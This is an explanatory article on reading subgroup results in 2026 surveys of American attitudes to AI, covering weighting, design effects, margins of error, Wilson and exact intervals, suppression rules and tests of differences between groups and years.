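# Subgroup results in surveys of attitudes to AI: how they mislead and how to report them

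## How surveys of AI attitudes produce figures for groups

Surveys of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) ask a sample of people the same questions and use the answers to estimate what a whole population thinks about issues such as whether AI will destroy jobs or whether governments should regulate it more tightly. AI developers, civil society groups and policymakers are among those who rely on this research, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

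Most of these surveys report a single percentage for everyone in the sample. They also split the same answers by age, sex, ethnicity, party or country, in a table that pollsters call a crosstab. Respondents who share a characteristic, such as being under 30, form a subgroup, and each box in the table is a cell.

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of them expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years. Among those under 30, the figure was 48%. Both figures come from the same week of interviews, but the overall result of 40% rests on far more of those interviews than the group result of 48%.

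### The path of one figure

Pew takes its respondents from a standing panel whose members answer its surveys repeatedly. Since 2018 it has recruited them by mailing a letter with a payment inside to households picked at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file. The file covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. The adult with the next birthday takes part, which stops the household from choosing whoever likes filling in surveys.

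Most people who receive the letter never become panel members. After weighting, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active by February 2026. Pew invited 5,854 panelists to the AI survey, and 5,119 (87%) completed it. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%. The letters went to people chosen at random, but after that people mostly decided for themselves whether to take part, and the later steps exist largely to correct for this.

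Pew asked respondents what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. They could choose from five answers running from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equally positive and negative" in the middle, or say that they were not sure. Pew varied the order so that neither end of the scale always came first. The published 40% combines the 20% who chose "somewhat negative" and the 20% who chose "very negative".

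Pew weighted the data before calculating those percentages. A weight is a number attached to each respondent that makes the sample match known population totals. Of the 5,119 respondents, 723 were aged 18 to 29, about 14% of the sample, while roughly a fifth of American adults are that age. Each young respondent therefore counts as about 1.4 people on average. Pew also invited every Asian member of its panel to get a more precise figure for a small group (an oversample), and the weights reduce those 554 people to their true share of the country. Pew matched the sample to census figures for traits such as age, sex, education and race, and to benchmarks for religion, party, internet use and the 2024 presidential vote. It then trimmed the most extreme weights.

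A weighted percentage is the total weight of the people who gave a particular answer, divided by the total weight of everyone in the group. If four respondents have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and only the first expects harm, the unweighted share is 25%, but the weighted share is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

Splitting the weighted answers by age gives the crosstab, here with the number of interviews behind each row:

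| Age | Interviews | Margin of error (points) | Positive | Equally both | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 723 | ±4.3 | 14% | 30% | 48% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 1,774 | ±2.6 | 17% | 32% | 39% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 1,323 | ±2.9 | 18% | 31% | 38% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 1,290 | ±3.0 | 15% | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| All adults | 5,119 | ±1.6 | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% |

Comparing 48% with 40% slightly understates the difference between under-30s and older adults, because the 40% includes the under-30s. The figure for adults aged 30 and over is about 38%. Part of the 13-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups reflects greater uncertainty among older people, since a fifth of the oldest group said they were not sure (last column), against 8% of the youngest. Excluding everyone who was not sure, the negative share is 52% among under-30s and 44% among those 65 and over, a gap of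 8 points.

The margin of error is half the width of a 95% interval for a percentage. The interval for under-30s runs from about 44% to 52%. If Pew could repeat the random draw many times and build an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the figure that the same survey would give if everyone took part. The margin for under-30s is nearly three times that for the whole sample, mainly because the sample includes so few of them, and partly because unequal weights make the effective sample size smaller than the number of interviews. The margin covers only chance variation from the random draw, not errors caused by badly worded questions or dishonest answers, however large those errors are.

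Most people see these figures in a later form, such as a chart or written summary. The Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026) charts this crosstab. It merges everyone aged 50 and over into one group, at 37%, and shows only the negative answers, as its note explains. The written summary describes the 48% as "roughly half", which is fair given the margin of error.

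News outlets then chose which figures to report. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) put the overall 40% in its headline. Three weeks after Pew's release, the left-wing British outlet Novara Media reported the age result. Sheera (2026), in *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*, correctly wrote that young Americans use AI the most and expect the most harm from it, but the headline turned this pattern among age groups into a false claim about users. That summer, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States and broke the answers down by use as well as by age. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month gave a negative answer, compared with 29% of heavy users. Among under-30s the share was 47%, above the overall 39%.

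Even a careful article can leave out the most useful number, the size of the subgroup. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), about a later Pew survey, ends with a methodology line that gives the size of the whole sample, 3,488 adults, but not how many of them were young.

### Two kinds of sample, and who uses them

Pew's panel is a probability sample, meaning that Pew drew it at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so each person had a known chance of selection. The main alternative is an opt-in sample of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for a reward. Much polling uses opt-in samples because they cost less and fill up quickly.

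YouGov, a commercial polling firm, reports that it drew the respondents for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from its opt-in panel and weighted them by traits including age, race, education and past votes. The firm can also adjust a sample before weighting it. For UMass Lowell's *Survey of American Adults* (2026), YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and matched them down to 1,000 on gender, age, race and education. In a YouGov poll on AI for CBS News (2026), the weights ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so one respondent could count fifty times as much as another.

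Both kinds of survey rely on weighting, and with a final response rate of 3%, Pew can hardly claim that chance alone determined who responded. The difference is that people volunteer for opt-in panels but cannot volunteer for Pew's. Weights can correct only for traits that the pollster measures and for which it has a population benchmark. The UMass Lowell poll's margin of error of ±4.05 points therefore holds only if its volunteers, once weighted, answer as everyone else would. Some volunteers also give false answers to collect the reward, and no margin of error accounts for that.

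The publisher of a figure is a rough guide to the kind of sample behind it. Gallup, the US polling company, surveys a panel that it recruited at random. Quinnipiac University has interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. Annenberg and Ipsos use randomly recruited online panels. In April 2026, Ipsos interviewed 2,560 adults on its US panel, KnowledgePanel, for ABC News and the Washington Post. The methodology note in Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of error of ±2 points, which includes the effect of weighting, and adds that sampling error is only one reason polls differ.

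Academic studies and think-tank polls more often buy their samples from commercial web panels. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults through one, Bovitz-Forthright, and describes the result as "nationally representative". This common phrase means that the sample should resemble the country, but it doesn't specify how people joined the panel. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters over web panels in June 2026. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of ±4.2 points and weighting that accounted for whether respondents had passed attention checks. Other well-known producers of academic and think-tank surveys are the University of Melbourne, which studies trust in AI across many countries with the accounting firm KPMG, and the think tank Rethink Priorities.

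Dreksler and colleagues could classify the sampling in 112 studies of attitudes to AI from 2014 to 2023, and only 18% of these used probability (random) samples. The rest recruited participants online: 39% of the total used quotas or weights to improve the match with the population, and 43% used neither. Nine in ten of the surveys in their database come from academic papers, so these shares describe academic research better than the polls that make the news.

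### The overall result and the group result

There is good reason to trust the overall American result, even though samples and questions vary this much. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that asked the public quite different questions. Roser used only probability samples and left out the many opt-in polls, because a panel anyone can join may give very biased results.

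The comparison uses a June Pew survey with a different question from the February one. The other surveys are Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the summer Annenberg survey, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a second Ipsos poll, published in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Survey | Adults | What it asked about AI | Negative | Positive | Took a middle answer |
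|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June (in Roser) | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% | None offered |
| ABC News, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | None offered |

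The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, mostly depending on whether people could pick a middle answer. Any single row quoted as "the share of Americans who are positive about AI" would therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as public opinion. The direction is the same in every row, though, and even the smallest gap, 15 points in the Ipsos poll, is far too wide for chance to explain in a sample of that size. The gap persisted in September, when Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the March question and got 53% against 34%.

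At first sight, the age result holds up. Under-30s were 8 points more negative than adults as a whole in each of four surveys that used random samples and differently worded questions. These were Pew's February survey, Gallup's (47% against 39%), Annenberg's and the Ipsos poll (65% against 57%).

The agreement is partly luck. Annenberg's figure for the young rests on 213 people, and in the spring wave of the same survey the gap was 11 points. The press release for that wave, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), gives a margin of ±3.5 points for the full sample but, for subgroups, only a note that the margin is larger. The pattern also depends on the question in a way that the overall result does not. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 78% of those born from 1997 to 2008, roughly the same age group as Pew's under-30s, were very or somewhat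 concerned about AI, close to the 80% of all adults. But 81% of the same group expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, against 70% of all adults.

Age is also the easy case, since nearly every survey records it and under-30s are a fifth of the population. Most group figures are for smaller groups, which usually only one survey has measured. The overall American result can be trusted because it comes from large random samples weighted to good population totals, and because five separate questions gave consistent results. What would make a group's figure as trustworthy?

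## How uncertain the figure for a small group is

Pew's 48% for under-30s comes from 723 interviews, which is a large group by the standards of AI polling. Anyone can use the number of interviews and the margin of error, which good pollsters publish, to calculate how much less precise the figure would be for a smaller group.

### From interviews to a margin

A random sample will, by luck, contain slightly too many or too few people who hold a given opinion. The standard error measures the typical size of that miss. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer,

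standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 723 people and a figure of 48%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, because about 95% of large random samples give a figure within that distance of the true one. The margin here would be 3.6 points.

The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%, so pollsters usually work out the margin for a result of 50% and let it stand for every figure in the group. The formula then becomes

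margin = 0.98 / √n

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many interviews. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a sample of 1,067 people, with a margin of ±3 points. About 160 of them would be Hispanic if the sample mirrored the country, and the margin for that group would be ±8 points.

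Pew publishes ±4.3 for under-30s, though, and not ±3.6. The weights account for the difference. If one respondent counts three times as much as another, that person's luck of selection also counts three times as much, and the result swings more from draw to draw. With weights w, the square of the standard error is p × (1 − p) × Σw² / (Σw)², where Σ means the sum over all respondents. A simple random sample would have the same error if its size were

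effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The four respondents in the earlier example, with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, have an effective sample size of 25 / 7, or about 3.6. Dividing the actual size by the effective size gives the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965. Here it is 1.12. Kish's formula for unequal weights gives the same number by adding one to the square of the weights' coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

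CBS News (2026) gives this formula and its inputs at the end of its May poll on AI. YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults, and the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The design effect is therefore about 1 + 0.8², or 1.64, so the 2,064 interviews are about as precise as 1,260 unweighted ones. The margin of error is about 2.8 points, which matches the published 2.7 apart from rounding. Without the weights, it would be 2.2.

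The same poll's crosstabs give only weighted counts, which makes the margin of error for a subgroup hard to judge. The count for Black respondents is 254, but YouGov may have interviewed more or fewer people than that. If it interviewed 254, and their weights vary as much as everyone else's, the margin is about ±8 points. If it interviewed 170 and weighted them up, the margin is nearly ±10.

Many polls understate their margins of error because they leave out the design effect, according to *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from the US polling firm Langer Research. Kish's formula is an approximation. It assumes that weights are unrelated to the answers, which Langer Research describes as the worst case, and it ignores other features of a sample's design that can add error.

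### What Pew's interviews are worth

Pew doesn't publish its individual weights in the report, but its margins already include their effect, so a reader can run the calculation backwards:

effective sample size = (0.98 / margin)²

The shortcut uses the margin as a proportion, so 4.3 points is 0.043. The last two columns below show the shortcut's results for the group sizes and margins that Gottfried and colleagues list for the February 2026 survey.

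| Group | Interviews | Margin with equal weights | Published margin | Effective sample size | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,119 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 | about 3,750 | 1.4 |
| White | 3,117 | ±1.8 | ±1.9 | about 2,660 | 1.2 |
| Ages 18–29 | 723 | ±3.6 | ±4.3 | 519 | 1.4 |
| Hispanic | 683 | ±3.7 | ±4.4 | 496 | 1.4 |
| Asian | 554 | ±4.2 | ±5.6 | 306 | 1.8 |
| Black | 505 | ±4.4 | ±4.9 | 400 | 1.3 |

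These are estimates because Pew rounds its margins to one decimal place. The true effective size for Asian adults could be from about 301 to 312. Pew does publish the effective size for one small group, people who had heard nothing about AI. It is 97, and the shortcut gives 96.

Pew interviewed 554 Asian adults, 49 more than the number of Black adults, yet its figures for Asian adults are less precise. The precision is lower because the weights of the 554 differ from one another. Correcting for the oversample doesn't lower it, since dividing all 554 weights by the same number changes nothing within the group. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe two likely sources of the differences. Each panelist starts with a weight that reflects the chance of being recruited, and Pew made an extra effort to recruit Asian adults in 2023, so people who joined that year probably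 start with lower weights than those who joined in other years. Pew also adjusts the weights of its Asian respondents to match census figures on the share born in the United States.

The oversample was still worthwhile. Even with a design effect of 1.8, the 554 interviews give a margin of error under 6 points, for a group that might otherwise have supplied only a few hundred interviews. The drawback is a larger design effect for the overall result, because weights there differ between ethnic groups as well as within them.

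Precision drops much faster when a table crosses two characteristics. Pew's appendix tables break answers down by one characteristic at a time, so the count of Asian adults under 30 is not among the published figures. If they make up the same 14% of Asian respondents as under-30s do of the whole sample, there are about 80 of them. Assuming the same design effect of 1.8, and that half are women:

| Group | Interviews | Effective sample size | Margin |
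|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,119 | about 3,750 | ±1.6 |
| Asian adults | 554 | 306 | ±5.6 |
| Asian adults under 30 | 80 (assumed) | 44 | ±15 |
| Asian women under 30 | 40 (assumed) | 22 | ±21 |

A result of 50% among Asian women under 30 would be compatible with a true figure from about 29% to 71%. To reduce the margin of error for Asian adults under 30 to ±3 percentage points, Pew would need to interview around 1,900 of them, more than a third of its whole survey.

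Pew's sample is unusually large. The AI Policy Institute's June poll of 1,007 likely voters has a margin of ±4.2 points, which implies an effective size of about 540 and a design effect of 1.85. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives results for 55 Hispanic respondents, 63% of whom supported government safety testing of AI models, compared with 59% of all respondents. If the weights vary as much among those 55 people as in the whole sample, their effective size is about 30 and the margin is ±18 points. Even with equal weights, it would be ±13 points. The table showing which party independents lean towards has a column for just 14 Hispanic respondents.

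All of these margins are minimums, because they count only random sampling error. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, when 5% should have, and the real uncertainty was roughly double the stated uncertainty. Some of the extra error comes from problems specific to elections, such as predicting who will vote. Attitude polls don't have those problems, but they also have no election result that would reveal their other errors.

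### Where the simple formula fails

The ±10.0 that Pew gives for people who had heard nothing about AI is the margin for a result of 50%. Among these people, 8% expected AI to have a positive impact on their own lives, and applying that margin gives an interval from −2% to 18%. Using 8% instead of 50% in the formula reduces the margin to 5.4 points, but intervals for smaller groups can still extend below zero. For a result of 10% in an effective sample of 30, the interval runs from −0.7% to 20.7%.

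The standard error formula fails when the figure is 0%. In the AIPI poll, 0% of the 55 Hispanic respondents were unsure whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance. Since p is zero, the standard error is also zero, which implies that no Hispanic likely voter in the country is unsure.

The interval is also too narrow on average, which is harder to notice than an impossible limit. Suppose that 10% of a population hold some view and a pollster interviews 30 people at random. In about 18% of such samples, at most one person will hold the view. The estimated percentage is then very low, and because the formula calculates the margin of error from that estimate, the interval is also very short and ends below 10%. Across all possible samples, the supposed 95% interval contains the true figure only about 81% of the time.

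Two other intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, turns the question around. It includes every possible true percentage P that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the survey result, but works out the standard error from P instead of from the result. Solving for P gives

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 and n is the effective sample size. The limits can never fall below 0% or above 100%, and the interval is lopsided when p is near either end, as it should be.

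The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true percentage at which a result at least as high as the one observed would happen 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the true percentage at which a result at least as low would happen 2.5% of the time. Korn and Graubard later adapted the interval for weighted surveys by replacing the number of interviews with the effective sample size, with a further adjustment when the survey covers few places. *Reliability of Estimates*, a National Center for Health Statistics guide for users of a US health survey, gives the formulas.

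Here is what each method gives for the 10% of people who had heard nothing about AI and expected it to have a positive impact on society, at an effective size of 97:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Published margin of ±10.0 | 0% to 20% |
| Simple formula at 10% | 4.0% to 16.0% |
| Wilson | 5.5% to 17.6% |
| Exact | 4.8% to 17.8% |

The published margin is too wide here, and the simple formula gives an interval that is too low at both ends. The exact interval is cautious. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it is wider than it needs to be. When zero out of 55 Hispanic voters are undecided, the exact interval runs from 0% to 6.5%, which is far more sensible than a margin of zero. Either interval would do for a poll report, and a spreadsheet can compute both.

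### When to publish nothing

Even with a correct interval, a pollster still has to decide whether to publish a figure whose interval is wide. The most carefully worked-out answer comes from outside polling. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the US government agency that publishes the country's health figures, needed an automatic rule for when to suppress a figure, because many of its reports have no room to print an interval beside every number. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (2017), by Parker, Talih, Malec and other members of an agency working group, sets out that rule.

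The agency first checks the size of the group, then the width of the exact interval. The absolute width is the upper limit minus the lower limit, and the relative width is the absolute width divided by the percentage.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 interviews, or effective size below 30 | Suppress |
| Interval 30 points wide or more | Suppress |
| Interval 5 points wide or less | Publish |
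| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, relative width above 130% | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, relative width 130% or less | Publish |

A figure that would otherwise pass goes to a statistical reviewer first if it is exactly 0% or 100%, or if it has fewer than 8 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of places sampled minus the number of strata they were drawn from, so the second condition matters mainly for surveys that interview in a limited number of places.

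Both the absolute and the relative width are necessary. NCHS used to judge a figure by its relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the percentage. That measure is too strict for very small percentages, because even a small error is large relative to them, and too lenient for very large ones. The relative width has the same defect, so Parker and colleagues combined it with an absolute limit.

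The width limits are usually stricter than the minimum of 30. At an effective size of 30, only percentages above about 82% have intervals narrow enough to publish. A result of 50% needs an effective size of about 47. At an effective size of 50, the smallest percentage that passes is about 18%, and at 100 it is about 10%. Very small percentages can also pass by the 5-point route, so with an effective size of 200, a result of 2.5% passes even though a result of 4% does not.

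In Pew's survey, 10% of people who had heard nothing about AI expected it to have a positive impact on society, and this figure only just passes. The group's effective sample size is 97, well above the minimum of 30, but the exact interval is 12.9 points wide, about 129% of the figure, against a limit of 130%. Because Pew publishes whole percentages, the unrounded result could be anything from 9.5% to 10.5%, and anything below about 9.9% would fail.

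The estimate that 8% expected a positive impact on their own lives clearly fails the standard, because its interval runs from about 3.5% to 15.3%, a relative width of 148%. The agency would still publish the finding that 92% of the group did not expect a positive impact on themselves, because the interval is equally wide in points but small relative to 92%. It would add a footnote warning that the remaining percentage may be unreliable. Readers can subtract 92 from 100, so suppressing the 8% mainly prevents headlines based on it, such as a claim that twice as many people in one group as in another expect to benefit from AI.

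### The simpler rules that pollsters use

Pollsters mostly decide whether to report a subgroup's results by the number of interviews alone. CNN (2025) publishes results only for subgroups with at least 125 interviews and prints "SN" in place of the rest. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, forbids users to report percentages from fewer than 50 respondents in one *Note on using the data*, but only recommends treating them with caution in another note with the same title.

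Pew's rule takes weighting into account. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has withheld results for any group with fewer than 100 interviews or an effective size below 50. When the effective size is between 50 and 100, Pew shows error bars in the chart. The "heard nothing" row, with 127 interviews and an effective size of 97, falls in that range. In its tables, Pew gives both numbers and the margin of error in a footnote.

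The rules give different answers for the cases in this section. For Asian adults under 30, the section uses the assumed 80 interviews and a result of 50%. For AIPI's Hispanic respondents, it uses an effective sample size of about 30.

| Rule | Heard nothing, 10% | Heard nothing, 8% | Asian under-30s, 50% | AIPI Hispanic, 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCHS | Publish | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
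| Pew | Publish, with error bars | Publish, with error bars | Withhold | Withhold |
| CNN | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Ofcom (under 50) | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |

A threshold of 50 interviews allows a margin of ±18 points, which seems hard to defend for a figure that will appear in a chart without its margin. CNN's threshold of 125 is safer, but it ignores the weights. A group of 127 people with weights as unequal as those of Pew's Asian respondents would have an effective size of only 70, and CNN's rule would still allow the result. But it would suppress a group of 110 with nearly equal weights and a margin of about ±9. A simple count has one advantage, which is that a pollster can fix it before seeing any answers and apply it to every question, whereas under the health-statistics rule the same group can appear in one table and be left out of the next.

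In slides published by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, Parker lists arguments against and for suppressing imprecise estimates. An imprecise estimate can still be informative, and some small groups may never reach a conventional standard even though people need information about them to make decisions. On the other hand, infographics and social media posts leave little room for caveats, and a misread figure reflects badly on the agency that published it. Most people see AI polls in those forms. That favours leaving imprecise figures out of charts, but not out of detailed tables that show the interval. In reports where analysts judge each estimate individually, the NCHS standard also lets them publish one that fails, provided they justify it and mark it as unreliable.

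Parker and colleagues also suggest merging subgroups or several years of data. Three surveys the size of Pew's would include about 240 Asian adults under 30, with an effective sample size of about 130 and a margin of error of ±8.5 points, which is enough to publish under every rule above. But the merged figure would be an average over the three surveys, and opinion about AI may have shifted between them.

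## When a difference between groups or years is real

A survey shows that opinion has shifted, or that two groups differ, only if chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap between the two figures. That gap has its own margin of error, which pollsters rarely report.

### The interval for a gap

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of under-30s expected AI to affect society negatively, against 39% of people aged 30 to 49. The margins of error are ±4.3 and ±2.6 points. The 9-point gap is less certain than either figure, because both contain sampling error. The two margins don't simply add up, though, since the errors in two separate groups are as likely to offset each other as to pile up. Their squares add:

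margin of the gap = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

That gives 5.0 points, so the gap is 9 ± 5, or between 4 and 14 points. Statisticians call a gap significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero, as this one does. If the two age groups really held the same view, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about once in 2,000 surveys.

The age difference in positive answers may not be real. Among under-30s, 14% expected a positive effect, against 17% of those aged 30 to 49. At percentages this low the margins of error shrink to about ±3.0 and ±2.0 points, and the gap is 3 ± 3.6 points, so the true gap could be zero or nearly 7 points. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and a gap of 4 would just count as significant. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether the two groups differ on this answer. Gottfried and colleagues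 warn under their tables that not all the differences shown are statistically significant, but they don't mark which ones are.

A difference between two groups can be significant even when their separate intervals overlap, so the common shortcut of requiring no overlap is too strict. In the same survey, 20% of under-30s and 26% of those aged 30 to 49 expected AI to be positive for them personally. With Pew's margins, the intervals run from 15.7% to 24.3% and from 23.4% to 28.6%, so they overlap, but the gap is 6 ± 5 percentage points, which excludes zero. When two groups have equal margins, a gap of 1.4 margins is already significant, but the intervals separate only once the gap exceeds two margins. In that case, waiting for the intervals to separate means applying a significance threshold of about 0.6% instead of the intended 5%.

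The formula also changes when both figures come from the same people, as when a pollster says that one answer leads another. A respondent who picks one answer can't pick the other, so the errors move in opposite directions and the lead is less certain than the formula for separate groups implies. For two answers with shares p₁ and p₂ in a group with effective sample size n,

margin of the lead = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

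Pew's June 2026 survey asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), Asian adults are the only ethnic group to lean towards "help" on any item. Their margin of error of ±5.9 points implies an effective sample size of about 276. "Help" led "hurt" by 12 ± 9 points on loneliness (37% to 25%) and by 13 ± 9 on stress. On depression the lead was 4 ± 9, and Kikuchi and colleagues rightly describe the two shares as similar.

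### "Significant" against "not significant"

A subtler mistake is to test two groups separately, find a significant result in one and not in the other, and conclude that the groups differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave an example in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and a second estimates 10 with the same standard error. The first is clearly significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which chance could easily produce.

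Gelman and Stern (2006) stress in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* that two results on either side of the significance cut-off can be far apart and still be compatible with each other. This goes beyond the familiar complaint that any cut-off is arbitrary. Gelman's later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), illustrates it with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there is no real effect. Suppose two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and 0.005, which most would regard as strong evidence. The results are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, but the difference between them is only about 1.1 of its own standard errors.

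This mistake is easy to make when a survey report describes how each group has changed over time. "Concern rose among the young but held steady among older people" sounds like a comparison, but it may rest on a separate test for each group rather than a test of whether the changes differed.

### A majority of under-30s

In August 2026, Pew published an article with a finding of exactly this kind. Each year from 2021 to 2026, it had asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a majority of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, for the first time. The shares who were more concerned, by age, were:

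| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Margin for 18–29 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | ±5.0 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | about ±5 (assumed) |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | about ±5 (estimated) |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | about ±4.3 (estimated) |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | ±4.2 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | ±4.7 |

The article gives no margin of error for any age group, but the health report by Kikuchi and colleagues, which uses the same interviews, lists 569 people under 30, with a margin of ±4.7 points. Pew Research Center (2025) lists 761 under-30s for the June 2025 survey, and Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) lists 895 for November 2021. The 2021 estimate is still the least precise of the three, because the weights varied so much that the 895 interviews gave only the precision of a simple random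 sample of about 384 people. The 569 interviews in 2026 were equivalent to a simple random sample of about 435.

The 2023 estimate uses the 2021 margin because the two surveys were similar in size and design. The 2024 estimate uses the February 2026 margin because the margin for the whole sample was ±1.6 in both surveys.

The article's finding contains three claims, and the evidence for them is not equally strong.

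The share rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%, and no reasonable adjustment would erase that rise of 24 ± 7 points. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question explained what AI was before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Later versions dropped the explanation, so December 2022 is the cleaner starting point. The rise from then is 26 points, which would be far beyond chance even if the 2022 margin were twice the assumed one. The new wording probably mattered little, since the overall share hardly moved when it was introduced (37% to 38%).

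Concern among under-30s rose from 47% to 55% over the last year, a change of 8 points with a margin of error of 6.3. The rise is significant (p ≈ 0.013), but the interval runs from about 2 points to 14, so the survey supports the claim that concern rose but gives little indication of whether the rise was small or large. Pew kept the same wording and the same mix of online and telephone interviews in both years, so a change of method is an unlikely explanation. Results over the last two years also support a real rise. Concern rose by 16 ± 6 points, and on a separate question, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

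The 2026 interval runs from 50.3% to 59.7%, so it only just excludes an even split. Pew rounds its percentages, so the unrounded figure could be as low as 54.5%, which would put the bottom of the interval at 49.8%. The 2026 share is still by far most likely a majority. The evidence that this is "for the first time" is a little weaker, because it also depends on the 2025 share having been below half, and that year's interval reaches 51.2%.

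Of the three claims, "majority" has the weakest support, and it appeared in the first sentence of the Axios story. The figure rose from 39% to 47% one year and from 47% to 55% the next. The second increase crossed 50%, but that doesn't make it a more important change in public opinion than the first.

McClain and Park write that concern "continues to climb for adults under 30", whereas the increase among older Americans came mainly in the first two years. Over the last year, concern rose by 8 ± 6 points among under-30s, which is significant, and by 3 ± 4 points among people aged 30 to 49, which is not. But the difference between the two changes is 5 points, with a margin of √(6.3² + 4.0²), or about 7.5, so we can't conclude from the last year's data that the young moved differently from people in their 30s and 40s.

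Comparing under-30s with everyone aged 30 and over gives the article more support. Under-30s are about a fifth of adults, so the overall figures of 50% and 52% imply that the share among older adults stayed near 51% in both years. The share among under-30s therefore changed by 7 or 8 points more, with a margin of error of about 7. The evidence is stronger over a longer period. Since 2023 the share has risen by 13 points among under-30s and by 3 among those aged 30 to 49, a difference of 10 points with an estimated margin of error of about 8.

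### The fall among people aged 50 to 64

McClain and Park don't discuss the other large change in their table. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 47%. Pew's methodology note for the 2023 survey gives no age breakdown, so the margin for that year has to be estimated. The margin for this age group was ±2.8 in 2021, and the 2023 survey was slightly larger, so ±2.8 is a cautious estimate. With that margin, the fall is 12 ± 4.5 points.

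That drop is nearly as large as the 13-point rise among under-30s over the same period, and Pew measures it more precisely because it interviews more people in their 50s than under 30. The share also fell every year, to 56%, then 52%, then 47%. The overall figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, mostly because the two opposite trends cancelled out.

The fall also changes how the age groups compare. The article describes under-30s as on par with people in their 30s and 40s and with those 65 and over, and the margins of error support this. But it omits the comparison with people aged 50 to 64, who do differ. Under-30s are now 8 ± 6 points more likely than that group to be concerned, whereas in 2023 they were 17 points less likely. The evidence for a headline such as "Concern falls among Americans in their 50s and early 60s" is stronger than the evidence for the word "majority".

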